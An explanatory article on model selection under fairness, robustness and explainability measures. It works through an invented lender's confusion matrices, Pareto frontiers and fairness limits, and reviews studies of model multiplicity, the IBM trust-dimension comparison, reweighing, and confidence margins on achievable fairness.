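# Choosing among candidate models on fairness and other trust measures, and setting the ranges those measures may take

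## Comparing several models for one task: the terms and a small example

Model selection is the step in a machine-learning project where a team chooses which of several models trained for the same task to use. The task may be to predict which loan applicants will repay, which prisoners will return to prison after release, or what words a speaker has said. The simplest rule is to choose the candidate model with the highest accuracy, the share of its predictions that are right. But accuracy is an average over everybody, and the people affected usually also care whether the errors fall mostly on one group, whether the model still works when the data are a little off, and whether anyone can explain its output. Properties like these are called trust dimensions.

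Comparing candidates on trust dimensions as well as accuracy helps in choosing a model and in learning about the task. For example, if a lender has already promised that its approval rates for men and women will be within three percentage points of each other, the results for a dozen trained models give a first idea of whether any model can meet that limit, and how much worse it would do on accuracy or other trust measures.

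### Why one task has many usable models

To build a model from records of past loans, a lender must choose an algorithm, such as logistic regression (a weighted sum of facts about the applicant) or a random forest (a vote among many decision trees). It must also choose the features, which are the facts the model can use, and the algorithm's settings, such as how strongly to penalise complicated rules. Training usually involves chance as well, and a random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, determines the results of the random steps. Most models produce a score, so the lender also needs a decision threshold, the lowest score at which it approves a loan. Changing any of these produces a different model, often one about as accurate as the last.

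*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, sorts such choices by how much the developer knows about their effect. Adding a penalty for unequal treatment is an intentional choice, taking a popular architecture off the shelf is a conventional one, and picking the seed is an arbitrary one, since nobody can tell what effect it will have until training is over. Researchers call the result of these choices model multiplicity, meaning that many models are about equally accurate on a task but differ in other properties or in individual predictions. An older name is the Rashomon effect, which Leo Breiman took in 2001 from Kurosawa's film about witnesses who give incompatible accounts of one crime. Under the review's formal definition, two models exhibit multiplicity if they differ by no more than a stated tolerance on every performance metric but by more than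 a stated tolerance on some other metric, which may measure fairness, robustness or any other property that matters in the setting.

Changing only the seed can change a model's fairness. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained one small network 50 times to predict income. The overall score hardly changed between runs, but the gap in error rates between women and men varied widely. Most of that variation disappeared when they fixed the order of the training examples and varied only the network's starting weights. It remained when they fixed the starting weights and varied the order. Their explanation is that predictions for under-represented groups are the least stable, so they change depending on which examples the network saw last.

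An ordinary accuracy check can miss large differences between models. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned one speech recognition model six times, changing only the random seed. On held-out recordings of the kind used in training, the six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a more varied collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that had done best on the familiar recordings did worst. For Black speakers, the worst-served group in another test set, the error rates differed by up to 4.68 points. The effect shrank when the training speech grew from 460 to 960 hours and became more varied, so its size depends on the training data. Six runs give only a rough estimate of that size.

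A team that picks the top scorer under these conditions leaves every other property to chance. It may not even get the most accurate model. Among the 50 networks that *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) compared, scores on the validation data, which developers use to choose between models, were a poor guide to scores on the test data. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) found that a model drawn at random from the equally accurate ones is typically much less fair than the fairest of them. Their calculation counts every possible pattern of yes and no decisions on a dataset, including patterns that no learning algorithm would find, so a real team may well gain less from looking for a fairer model.

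The most accurate of several models can also miss most of the cases it is meant to find. Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) report that its predictions for people released in 2019 were right 71.5% of the time, against about 64% for two models they trained themselves. But RisCanvi's accuracy came largely from predicting that hardly anyone would return to prison. It missed 84% of those who did, while the new models missed 17% and 12%. The two new models were nearly equal in accuracy but differed in fairness. The largest difference between groups in the rate of false alarms was 2.5 percentage points for one and 11.4 for the other.

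Equally accurate models sometimes differ less than this. Singh and Castillo also collected 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar error gaps. The models weighted the facts about a prisoner quite differently, but two of them picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people. A team has to measure how much the candidates differ on its own task.

### Fairness metrics from a confusion matrix

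The remaining definitions use an invented lender as an example. It has trained six models, A to F, and tests them on 2,000 past applicants whom it kept out of training, 1,000 from each of two groups. The share of applicants who repay, called the base rate, is 0.80 in group 1 (800 people) and 0.70 in group 2 (700 people). The example assumes that the lender knows whether each of the 2,000 would have repaid. Real lenders observe repayment only for people they lent to. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) discusses this difficulty.

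A confusion matrix counts decisions against outcomes. For model B it looks like this:

| Decision under model B | Group 1, repays | Group 1, defaults | Group 2, repays | Group 2, defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 712 | 50 | 595 | 57 |
| Refuse | 88 | 150 | 105 | 243 |

A decision is right if it approves someone who repays or refuses someone who defaults. There are 712 + 150 + 595 + 243 = 1,700 right decisions, so the accuracy is 0.85. The fairness metrics are calculated from the same eight numbers.

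| Rate | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: approved, out of all applicants | 762/1,000 = 0.76 | 652/1,000 = 0.65 | 0.11 |
| True positive rate: approved, out of those who repay | 712/800 = 0.89 | 595/700 = 0.85 | 0.04 |
| False positive rate: approved, out of those who default | 50/200 = 0.25 | 57/300 = 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Precision: those who repay, out of the approved | 712/762 = 0.93 | 595/652 = 0.91 | 0.02 |

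The selection-rate gap compares only who gets a loan. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the documentation of an open-source toolkit, calls a gap of zero demographic parity. Dividing the two selection rates instead of subtracting them gives the adverse impact ratio (AIR), here 652/762, or 0.86. The same difference can correspond to very different ratios. Approval rates of 0.16 and 0.05 also differ by 0.11, but their ratio is 0.31. In US employment law, a ratio below four-fifths can serve as initial evidence of discrimination, and developers often use that threshold as a general test of fairness. Fairlearn's documentation describes this use as wrong in most settings, and even in employment cases a ratio below the threshold does not prove discrimination.

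Unlike selection rates, the true positive rate gap accounts for who would have repaid. It is the difference between the two groups in the share of good risks who get a loan, and a gap of zero is called equal opportunity. Equalized odds is stricter because it also requires equal false positive rates. Fairlearn reports the larger of the two gaps as a single figure, which is 0.06 for model B. The precision gap compares the share of approved applicants in each group who would repay. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025), a study of mortgage lending, lists equal precision as positive predictive parity. These metrics can conflict, so a lender that promises "fairness" has to say which one it means.

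The lender also has to fix how it will measure fairness. *One Model Many Scores* (2023), using a model of public health insurance coverage, found that evaluation choices alone could give the same model vastly different fairness scores, so someone could make a discriminating model look fair. Fairlearn's worked example, with 18 records, has a selection-rate gap of 0.25 and an equalized-odds gap of 1.0, the worst possible value. The equalized-odds figure depends on just three people. Six candidates are comparable only if the lender scores all of them on the same people, with the same groups and the same metric, and even then the scores carry sampling error.

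Two other common trust dimensions are robustness and explainability. Robustness is how stable a model's predictions remain when the inputs contain small errors or when the people it is used on differ from those in the training data. Explainability is how well a person can find out which facts about an applicant led to a prediction.

### Dominated models and the frontier

The lender settles on the selection-rate gap as its fairness metric. Its six candidates score as follows.

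| Candidate | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.18 | none |
| B | 0.85 | 0.11 | none |
| C | 0.84 | 0.12 | B |
| D | 0.83 | 0.06 | none |
| E | 0.80 | 0.05 | none |
| F | 0.79 | 0.09 | D and E |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. B is more accurate than C and has a smaller gap, so B dominates C, and nothing on these two metrics favors choosing C. D and E each dominate F in the same way. The remaining models, A, B, D and E, form the trade-off frontier, also called the Pareto frontier. Switching from one of them to another always improves one metric and worsens the other.

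Each further reduction in the gap is smaller and lowers accuracy more. Moving from A to B lowers accuracy by 0.01, which means 20 more wrong decisions among the 2,000 applicants, and narrows the gap by 0.07. Moving from B to D adds 40 wrong decisions and narrows the gap by another 0.05. Moving from D to E adds 60 and narrows it by 0.01. A and B are also an example of multiplicity, because a lender that regards a difference of 0.01 in accuracy as immaterial has two equally good models, though A has a much larger gap. If the lender had chosen on accuracy alone, it would have taken A and might never have computed the gap.

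### When no candidate meets the demand

If the lender had announced before training that it required a gap of at most 0.03 and an accuracy of at least 0.83, none of the six models would have met both requirements. Four are accurate enough, but the smallest gap among them is D's 0.06.

The lender can loosen the gap limit to 0.06, so that D qualifies. A limit of 0.05 would not help as long as the accuracy floor stays at 0.83, because E is the only model with a gap that small, and its accuracy is 0.80.

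Lowering the accuracy floor alone admits none of the six candidates, since none has a gap of 0.03 or less. With the floor at 0.80 and the gap limit at 0.05, E qualifies. A lower floor does make room for models that the lender has not built, but some of them are poor choices. Approving everybody gives a gap of zero and an accuracy of 0.75, the share of all applicants who repay. If the lender flips a coin for each applicant, approving on heads and following model D on tails, it can expect a gap of 0.03 and an accuracy of 0.79. That meets the gap limit by ignoring the evidence on half the applicants, which whoever set the limit is unlikely to have intended.

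Or the lender can keep both numbers as they are and look for better models or better data. The search might cover other types of algorithm, which Samad and colleagues call a horizontal search, rather than different settings of one type. It might also include the gap in what the algorithm optimises. In the Catalan study, Singh and Castillo improved both the data and the models. They turned the legal definition of reoffending into a labelling procedure, which gave them a dataset 17 times as large as the one behind RisCanvi. The simple scoring models they trained on it had smaller error gaps than RisCanvi and a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on those who reoffended and those who did not) of 70% instead of 55%. They then searched for fairer models whose training objective was within 1% of the best found, and reduced the largest difference in error rates between any two groups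 to 5% on the 2019 releases. Other searches may not succeed, but this result is a reason to try the third option before compromising on either number.

### Observed, feasible and allowable ranges

That choice depends on what we can conclude from the failure of six models. The observed range of a metric is the set of values found among the trained candidates. Here the gap runs from 0.05 to 0.18, or from 0.06 to 0.18 among the models that meet the accuracy floor of 0.83. The allowable range is the set of values that the people responsible will accept in a deployed model, initially 0 to 0.03. The feasible range is the set of values that some model can reach, given the data and the other requirements. It cannot be determined from the other two ranges.

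The difference in base rates limits how accurate any rule can be at a given gap. A perfectly accurate rule would approve exactly those who repay, so its gap would equal that difference, 0.10. To close the gap with as few errors as possible, the lender could refuse 100 good risks in group 1 or approve 100 bad ones in group 2. Either way, the lender makes 100 errors in 2,000 decisions, so the accuracy is 0.95. Reducing the gap to 0.03 takes 70 errors, for an accuracy of 0.965.

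Laufer and colleagues prove the general version. They define a firm's utility as the true positive rate minus λ times the false positive rate, where λ expresses how much false positives cost relative to what true positives bring in. If group 1 has the higher base rate and the firm may randomise some decisions, an alternative with no gap and no loss of utility exists exactly when the utility of the firm's current model is at most

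U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with good and bad outcomes, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the base rates. For the invented lender, when λ is one third, ranking models by utility gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, and the threshold corresponds to the same accuracy of 0.95. All six candidates are well below that threshold, so the lender cannot defend its gap by claiming that unequal base rates make a gap unavoidable at its level of accuracy.

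A zero-gap model may be unattainable, because the rules in this calculation use the true outcomes, which no lender has when it decides. Laufer and colleagues say that a reasonable model cannot reach every point inside the limit. The smallest gap among trained models, on the other hand, may be larger than the smallest feasible gap. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks at a time and still point out that a pool captures only the good models its training procedure can reach. So for accuracies of at least 0.83, the lender knows only, so far, that the smallest feasible gap is between zero and D's 0.06.

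This is why a team should be slow to change the allowable range to fit the models it happened to train. The case for accepting a gap of 0.06 is weak after six models, but becomes much stronger if a serious search keeps ending near that value. Even then, a value is not acceptable just because it is achievable. The lender could achieve a gap of 0.18 by deploying A.

### A third metric, and the difference between a limit and a weight

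Now the lender adds robustness, which it measures by introducing small errors into the applicants' recorded incomes and debts and calculating the share of decisions that stay the same. The scores are 0.88 for A, 0.90 for B, 0.96 for C, 0.91 for D, 0.92 for E and 0.89 for F.

B no longer dominates C, because C is more robust. No other candidate matches C's robustness score of 0.96, so C joins the frontier. F stays out because D still beats it on all three metrics. The models already on the frontier stay there. Barring exact ties, a new metric can only add models to a frontier, so a team that measures many properties may find nearly every candidate on it. The frontier rules out bad choices, but the team still has to choose among the models that remain.

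To pick a model, the lender can set limits or combine the metrics into one weighted score. With accuracy and the gap alone, a simple score is accuracy minus w times the gap, where w is the number of points of accuracy the lender will give up to reduce the gap by one point. A has the highest score when w is below about 0.14, B from there to 0.4, D from 0.4 to 3, and E above 3. C and F never score highest.

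At w = 1, D has the highest combined score, 0.77. D also wins if we exclude models with a gap above 0.10 and choose the most accurate of the rest. But the two methods can disagree when a new candidate is added. A seventh model with an accuracy of 0.95 and a gap of 0.17 would have a combined score of 0.78, so it would displace D despite having nearly three times the gap. The limit would exclude this model however accurate it was. A limit also has a weakness, which is that it ignores the size of the gap except for whether it exceeds the threshold. It treats gaps of 0.01 and 0.10 as equally good, but rejects 0.101.

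A lender can use both, setting limits on the measures it will not compromise on and using a score for the rest. The order matters because the limits may leave too few models for the score to compare. If the lender requires a robustness of at least 0.95, the only candidate left is C, which had been ruled out on two metrics.

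## Four algorithms compared on five trust dimensions: the IBM study

*An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Singh, Varshney and colleagues, 2021) compared real models, unlike the six fictional ones in the lender example. Three of its four authors worked at IBM Research. The team knew of no earlier study that had measured all five properties together for several algorithms on several datasets.

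The IBM study tested logistic regression, random forests, gradient boosting and a multilayer perceptron. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. A multilayer perceptron is a simple neural network. The eight datasets range in size from 297 heart patients to more than a million mortgage applications.

| Dataset | Outcome to predict | Share with that outcome, by group | Shifted data |
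|---|---|---|---|
| US mortgages, 2018 | Approved | White 94.1%, Black 85.7% | 11 Northeastern states |
| Mexican households | Poor | Young 39.5%, old 29.7% | Rural households |
| Adult (US census) | Income above $50,000 | White 26.9%, non-white 13.9% | People from other countries |
| Bank marketing | Opens a term deposit | Under 25 18.8%, older 11.1% | Contacts from September to December |
| Financial inclusion in Africa | Has a bank account | Men 19.5%, women 11.1% | Uganda |
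| US medical spending | High spending | White 10.3%, Black 6.8% | The next year's participants |
| German credit | Good credit | Men 71.4%, women 64.7% | 37 people who are not foreign workers |
| Heart disease | Has heart disease | Above average age 59.8%, below 30.4% | None |

The shifted data are records that the team kept out of training because they differ from the rest in a known way. The team divided the remaining records into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once (5-fold cross-validation). They did this for each algorithm twice, first on the original training data and then after a fairness correction. This produced 320 trained models, which the team also tested on shifted data when available.

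### The measures

For fairness, the study uses the disparate impact ratio, another name for the adverse impact ratio (1 means equal rates).

The explainability score depends on a program called LIME, which explains one prediction at a time. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a person's record, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights indicate which facts mattered most for that person. To check the weights, Singh and colleagues measured how much each fact affected the model's confidence in its prediction. They call the correlation between those effects and LIME's weights "faithfulness." Faithfulness is high if, for example, LIME gives income the largest weight and the model's confidence also depends most on income. It does not measure whether a loan officer would understand the explanation.

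Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to deliberate manipulation. An attacker looks for a small change to a record that reverses the model's decision. The study's score is the average size of the smallest such change that the HopSkipJump search algorithm could find, so a higher score is better. The score can overstate robustness, because a better search might find smaller changes.

The team assessed robustness to distribution shift by recalculating all the other measures on the shifted data and looking at how much they had changed.

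### Reweighing

The fairness correction was reweighing, which Amsterdam later applied to a welfare screening model. Reweighing changes how much each training record counts without changing the records. Suppose the lender trains on 2,000 past applicants with the same repayment rates as before.

The lender first counts the people in each combination of group and outcome. It then works out how many there would be if repayment had nothing to do with group. Since 75% of all applicants repay, 750 of the 1,000 people in each group would repay. The lender divides the expected count for each combination by the actual count to get the weight.

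| Group and outcome | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, repays | 800 | 750 | 0.94 |
| Group 1, defaults | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Group 2, repays | 700 | 750 | 1.07 |
| Group 2, defaults | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |

In symbols, the weight for group g and outcome y is P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y). The lender then trains the model as usual, except that a mistake on a record with weight 1.25 counts 1.25 times as much as normal. In the weighted data both groups repay at the same rate, so group membership, or anything that stands in for it, is less useful for predicting risk. Approval rates may still differ between the groups because their incomes and debts may differ.

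The weights can be far from 1 when one combination is much more common than expected by chance. In the mortgage data, the formula gives a refused Black applicant a weight of about 0.45 and a refused White applicant about 1.09.

### No algorithm won everywhere

| Algorithm | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Faithfulness | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | Best on 7 of 8 datasets | Among the worst | Often in the bottom two | Among the best |
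| Random forest | Good on most | Good on most | Usually second | Among the best |
| Logistic regression | Relatively poor | Often good | Usually best | Relatively poor |
| Neural network | Poor | Better, mainly on large datasets | Usually worst | Often worst |

Boosting, random forests and logistic regression each have a strength the other two lack, so none of them dominates another. The neural network comes closest to being dominated. A team that wanted one algorithm with no serious weakness would probably have picked the random forest, even though it ranked no higher than second in accuracy on most datasets.

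The table has no fairness column because the algorithms' ranking on fairness changed from one dataset to the next. On the mortgage data, the disparate impact ratio was 0.25 for logistic regression and 0.95 for boosting. On the bank data, two models were biased against young people and the other two were strongly biased against older people. On the Adult and Mexican data, all four models were about equally unfair, so switching between them would not have solved the problem.

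Reweighing substantially reduced the disparity in every case, though less for random forests than for the other algorithms. Boosting and random forests lost little accuracy, while the neural network often lost more. Adversarial robustness also tended to fall, sometimes markedly. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025), a review of how improving one trust dimension can harm another, describes a possible reason. Fairness corrections can move the model's decision boundary closer to the training records, so that a smaller change is enough to push a record across it.

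Under distribution shift, accuracy fell by 10 to 15% for some models on the Mexican, African and bank data. Boosting usually lost the least accuracy. Boosting and random forests were the most robust to attack on familiar data, but they lost much of that advantage on the shifted data. Fairness also worsened considerably. A fairness ratio inside the allowable range on the test data may therefore fall outside it when the lender moves into a new region.

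### How far to trust these results

Boosting's ratio of 0.95 on mortgages may mean very little, because lenders had approved about 94% of the applications. A model that approved everybody would have an accuracy of 0.94 and a perfect ratio of 1, while one that reproduced every past decision would have a ratio of 0.91. Boosting had high accuracy, a ratio above 0.91 and generally weak balanced accuracy, as we would expect from a model that approves nearly everyone. The study prints no confusion matrices, so we can only infer that boosting did this.

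The ratio of 0.25 for logistic regression is oddly low. Even if that model approved every White applicant, it approved at most a quarter of Black applicants, whereas lenders had approved 86%. The study does not give the decision thresholds, which may account for much of the difference between the two models. A team that required a ratio of at least 0.8 would accept the boosting model, but it would need a second limit, such as one on how many bad risks the model approves, to check whether the model screens applicants at all.

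The printed formula for balanced accuracy also differs from the usual one. It averages the share of positive predictions that are right and the share of negative predictions that are right, whereas the usual formula averages the accuracy on people with the outcome and the accuracy on people without it. For the lender's model B, the usual formula gives 0.83 and the printed one 0.80. The difference could be much larger on the mortgage data, where a model that correctly refused one applicant and approved all the others would score 0.50 on the usual formula and 0.97 on the printed one. Boosting's poor scores fit the usual formula better, so the printed one may be only a misprint.

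Each run measured adversarial robustness on 20 random records and faithfulness on 50, very few for a dataset of 930,000 mortgage applications. Logistic regression also has an advantage on faithfulness, because LIME's explanations are weighted sums and logistic regression is built on one. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, notes that LIME's explanations can also change from one run to the next because it alters records at random.

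Some of the losses under shift reflect changes in the population that no model could have learned from the training data. In the bank data, 11% of customers in the training months opened a deposit, compared with 20% in the later months. A rule that always predicted "no" would have lost over eight points of accuracy as a result. In the Adult dataset, white people were more likely than non-white people to have a high income in the training data, but less likely in the shifted data.

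The study shows that the choice of algorithm can greatly affect fairness, but four candidates per dataset are too few to show what range of fairness values is feasible. Singh and colleagues planned to test more settings of each algorithm in a longer version of the paper.

### Newer algorithms, similar gaps

The neural network's poor result in 2021 is partly out of date. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* still found that random forests and XGBoost, a widely used gradient boosting program, beat every neural network it tested on credit risk. But developers now also offer tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained once on many tables, often synthetic ones. Such a model can make predictions for a new table from labelled examples, without further training. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared one of them, TabPFN, with XGBoost on 49 datasets,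 both clean and with eight kinds of corruption. TabPFN had the higher average score in all nine conditions, by 0.014 to 0.046, though in one the difference could be due to chance.

These more accurate models are not fairer. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) ran six ordinary models on 120 prediction tasks from US census surveys. Average accuracy ranged from 0.716 to 0.771, while the average selection-rate gap stayed between 0.106 and 0.121. The averages may hide large differences on single tasks, like the one on mortgages. Still, they suggest that only swapping one standard algorithm for another is unlikely to improve fairness much.

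Changing the training had a larger effect. Kenfack and colleagues built a foundation model, FairTFM, whose training penalises it for retaining information that reveals a person's group. One version had an average accuracy of 0.729 and a gap of 0.077, so it dominates ordinary logistic regression, which had an accuracy of 0.728 and a gap of 0.107. An earlier model, FairPFN, had the smallest gap, 0.043, but an accuracy of only 0.690. Kenfack and colleagues say FairTFM dominates FairPFN. On the selection-rate gap, this is true only if we count versions of FairTFM saved partway through training, and a team would need extra validation data to find those.

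Teams can also train for two trust dimensions at once. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained logistic regression and a small neural network on records from the Adult dataset, altered to mislead the models. This made both models much more robust, but on unaltered records the gap between men's and women's selection rates stayed above 18 percentage points. When they added a limit on the difference between the groups' average scores, the gap under attack fell from about 19 points to 9. The limit also lowered balanced accuracy by 3 to 5 points, but both models still did better under attack than models with ordinary training.

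But the limit also reversed the neural network's gap in true positive rates, from 9.9 points higher for men to 9.8 points higher for women. These averages come from three runs and vary by about five points, so the exact figures are uncertain. A team that tracked only selection rates would have seen the gap in those rates halve and missed the new disadvantage for men.

### Can causal knowledge remove the conflicts?

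Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues argued in *Position*, a May 2026 conference paper, that many of these trade-offs are avoidable. They say each trust dimension requires predictions to stay stable under some change. Fairness requires this when a person's group changes, and robustness when the setting changes. Conflicts arise when a method suppresses every statistical link to what changes, including useful links. A team that knows the causal relationships can suppress only the links it objects to.

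Their example is a simulation of 6,000 patients in which a model predicts who will return to hospital within 30 days. Age affects the outcome through laboratory results, which they treat as legitimate, and through insurance type, which they treat as an unfair stand-in for age. An ordinary fairness penalty does not distinguish between the two routes, so it weakens both and reduces accuracy. The causal model uses only the laboratory results and the identity of the hospital. It ranked first of five methods on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. A method with partial causal knowledge and data from more hospitals was the most robust when tested on a hospital outside its training data.

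The comparison heavily favours the causal model, and Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge most of the reasons. They gave it the true causal graph behind the artificial data, which a real team would have to guess. Its explainability score is guaranteed to be perfect, because the score is the share of the variation in predictions that comes from laboratory results and hospital, and the model has no other inputs. The fairness and privacy scores both depend on how much the predictions use or reveal insurance type, which the model never receives. It was also the only method that received the hospital's identity directly, which may explain some of its accuracy.

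Results on real data are more mixed. TabPFN learned from synthetic tables generated by causal models. In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) tested whether this made it fairer and more robust on four real datasets. They added a fake feature that predicted the outcome in the training data, then reversed its meaning in the test data. On heart disease data, TabPFN kept the same prediction for 87% of patients, compared with 51% for logistic regression. On law school data, the figure was only 27% for TabPFN, compared with 62% for a random forest.

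Causal pre-training did little for fairness when certain people were missing from the data. After Liu and colleagues removed most of the women with long working hours from the Adult sample, TabPFN's selection-rate gap rose from 0.16 to 0.23 and logistic regression's from 0.13 to 0.21. They call causal pre-training "helpful but insufficient". This is only an indirect test of the argument in *Position*, because TabPFN had no information about which causal routes were unfair in these datasets.

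### Grading how widely a team compared models

Comparisons like these are becoming part of what outside reviewers ask for. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, published a rubric in January 2026 for independent experts who assess how an organisation built an AI system. One row grades the range of models that the team considered:

| Grade | What the reviewer finds |
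|---|---|
| Lagging | Results for one model only |
| Basic | A small set of models, with no justification for the choice |
| Intermediate | A small set, with a choice justified by resources and deployment constraints |
| Industry-leading | Many models from simple to complex, a reasonable range of settings for each, and results on all relevant metrics |

By this standard, a company that repeated the IBM study on its own data would probably not earn the top grade, because it would have tried four algorithms without exploring their settings. Another row calls for confidence intervals on each metric, which would show how uncertain a robustness score from 20 records is.

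Kim and colleagues tried the rubric on a document-tagging tool and a system for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts, who mostly found the rubric sound. The researchers did not collect the systems' performance results, so it is unknown whether teams with higher grades choose better models. One expert doubted that companies would volunteer for such a review.

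## Estimating how fair a model can be on a given dataset

A company that earns the rubric's top grade still knows only how its own candidate models perform. Among the invented lender's models that are accurate enough, the fairest is D, with a selection-rate gap of 0.06. The lender wanted 0.03, and it cannot tell whether that is impossible with its data or whether it stopped searching too soon. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (Taufiq, Ton and Liu, 2024) presents a way to estimate the smallest attainable gap from the data, with margins of error.

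They oppose using one fairness limit for every dataset. Their example is crime datasets from two communities. Crime rates are the same for all racial groups in the first, but historical factors have left one group with a much higher rate in the second. A model that treats the groups alike loses more accuracy in the second community, so a limit that reduces accuracy only slightly in the first may be impractical there.

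### The trade-off curve

For any required accuracy ψ, the trade-off curve gives the smallest fairness violation among models that are at least that accurate:

τ*(ψ) = min Φ(h), over all models h in H with acc(h) ≥ ψ

H is a class of models, such as all neural networks of a certain design, and Φ(h) is the fairness violation of model h, for example its selection-rate gap. If no model in the class reaches ψ, Taufiq and colleagues set the value to 1, the worst possible. The curve never falls as ψ rises, because a stricter requirement leaves fewer models to choose from.

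The lender's six candidates give a crude version of the curve. Among them, the smallest gap is 0.05 at a required accuracy of 0.80, 0.06 at 0.83, 0.11 at 0.85 and 0.18 at 0.86. The true curve may be lower, since the lender may have missed better models. The measured values may also be inaccurate, because the formula covers everyone the model could be used on, but the lender has only 2,000 test records.

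### Tracing the curve with many models

The usual way to trace the curve is to train models with a fairness penalty. A neural network learns by changing its weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad its predictions are. The developer adds a second term:

loss = prediction error + λ × unfairness

When λ is zero, the network is trained only for prediction. Increasing λ trades more accuracy for fairness. Each value of λ produces one model, which gives one point near the curve.

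Taufiq and colleagues penalise the difference between the groups' average scores, where each score lies between 0 and 1. The selection-rate gap cannot serve as the penalty because a small change in an applicant's score usually leaves the decision, and therefore the gap, unchanged. This gives the training algorithm no direction in which to adjust the model. However, groups with equal average scores can still have different selection rates. If everyone in group 1 scores 0.55, while half of group 2 scores 0.9 and the other half 0.2, the averages are equal, but a threshold of 0.5 approves all of group 1 and only half of group 2.

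*The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) describes the full procedure: train a model for each λ on each of several random splits of the data, test them all, and discard the dominated ones. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), by Agarwal and colleagues, sets a limit on the fairness violation instead of a penalty weight. It turns the problem into a series of ordinary classification problems in which some mistakes are weighted more heavily than others. The method works with any type of classifier, but it handles only one fairness definition at a time and requires each person's group during training. A team that wants the whole curve must repeat it for many limits.

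The repetition takes a lot of computing time. Taufiq and colleagues ran most methods about 40 times per experiment. On their text dataset, a single run took about five hours, so 40 runs would take one processor more than eight days.

### One network in place of forty

*You Only Train Once*, a 2020 conference paper by Dosovitskiy and Djolonga, proposed a method for any loss with adjustable weights that takes less computation than training a separate network for each setting. The network receives the weights, λ, as an extra input, and λ varies throughout training so that the network learns to handle many values. After training, the user enters a λ and gets the predictions for that value.

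Taufiq and colleagues adapted this to fairness. They drew a new λ between 0.000001 and 10 for each batch of training examples. Two small side networks turned λ into a multiplier and an offset for values inside the main network. Training took 105 minutes on average, about as long as training one of the 40 ordinary models.

For their two tabular datasets, though, the main model was a logistic regression, and λ affected only its final score, multiplying everyone's score by the same positive number and adding the same offset. This doesn't change the ranking, so changing λ only moves a single approval threshold. Separately trained models can also weigh the facts about each person differently, so we should expect the single network to miss some of the better trade-offs on these datasets.

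In *You Only Debias Once*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead train two sets of weights together, one for accuracy alone and one for accuracy and fairness, and the user picks a blend of the two. This needs twice the memory of an ordinary model and took 36% longer to train. On a census employment task, their timing table lists 4.25 seconds for the blended model and 3.53 for an ordinary one, though their text swaps the two times. Going by the table, training 100 ordinary models would take about 353 seconds. The blends did about as well as separately trained models in most comparisons.

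### From a test sample to an upper limit

A curve from either method still depends on which people are in the test sample. Taufiq and colleagues randomly split 2,000 records from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, in two and tested the same network on both parts. At accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66, the network looked less fair on one part than on the other. Someone who saw only the two curves might have concluded that they came from different models, one better than the other.

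To allow for this, they use calibration data, which are records kept out of training. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a share measured in a random sample is likely to be from the true share. For n records and an error probability of α, the margin is

δ = √( ln(2/α) / 2n )

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(2/α) is 3.69. With 2,000 records, the margin is ±√(3.69/4,000) = ±0.03. With 300 records, it is ±√(3.69/600) = ±0.08. A measured accuracy of 0.85 therefore has an interval of 0.82 to 0.88 with 2,000 records and 0.77 to 0.93 with 300. Halving the margin takes four times as many records.

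Margins for fairness metrics are wider. One method in the paper pairs each member of the smaller group with a random member of the other and averages the differences between their decisions. Each difference can be −1, 0 or 1, which is twice the range of a right-or-wrong score, so the margin doubles. There are also only as many pairs as members of the smaller group, which widens it further. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the lender's margin is about 0.09 for the selection-rate gap and 0.10 for the true positive rate gap, which includes only applicants who repay.

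If only 100 of the 2,000 applicants belonged to group 2, the margin for the selection-rate gap would be 0.27, and the pairing would leave out 1,800 members of group 1. The lender would do better to calculate a margin for each group's approval rate and add the two margins, which gives 0.18. With either method, a small group makes the gap uncertain, however many records the other group has.

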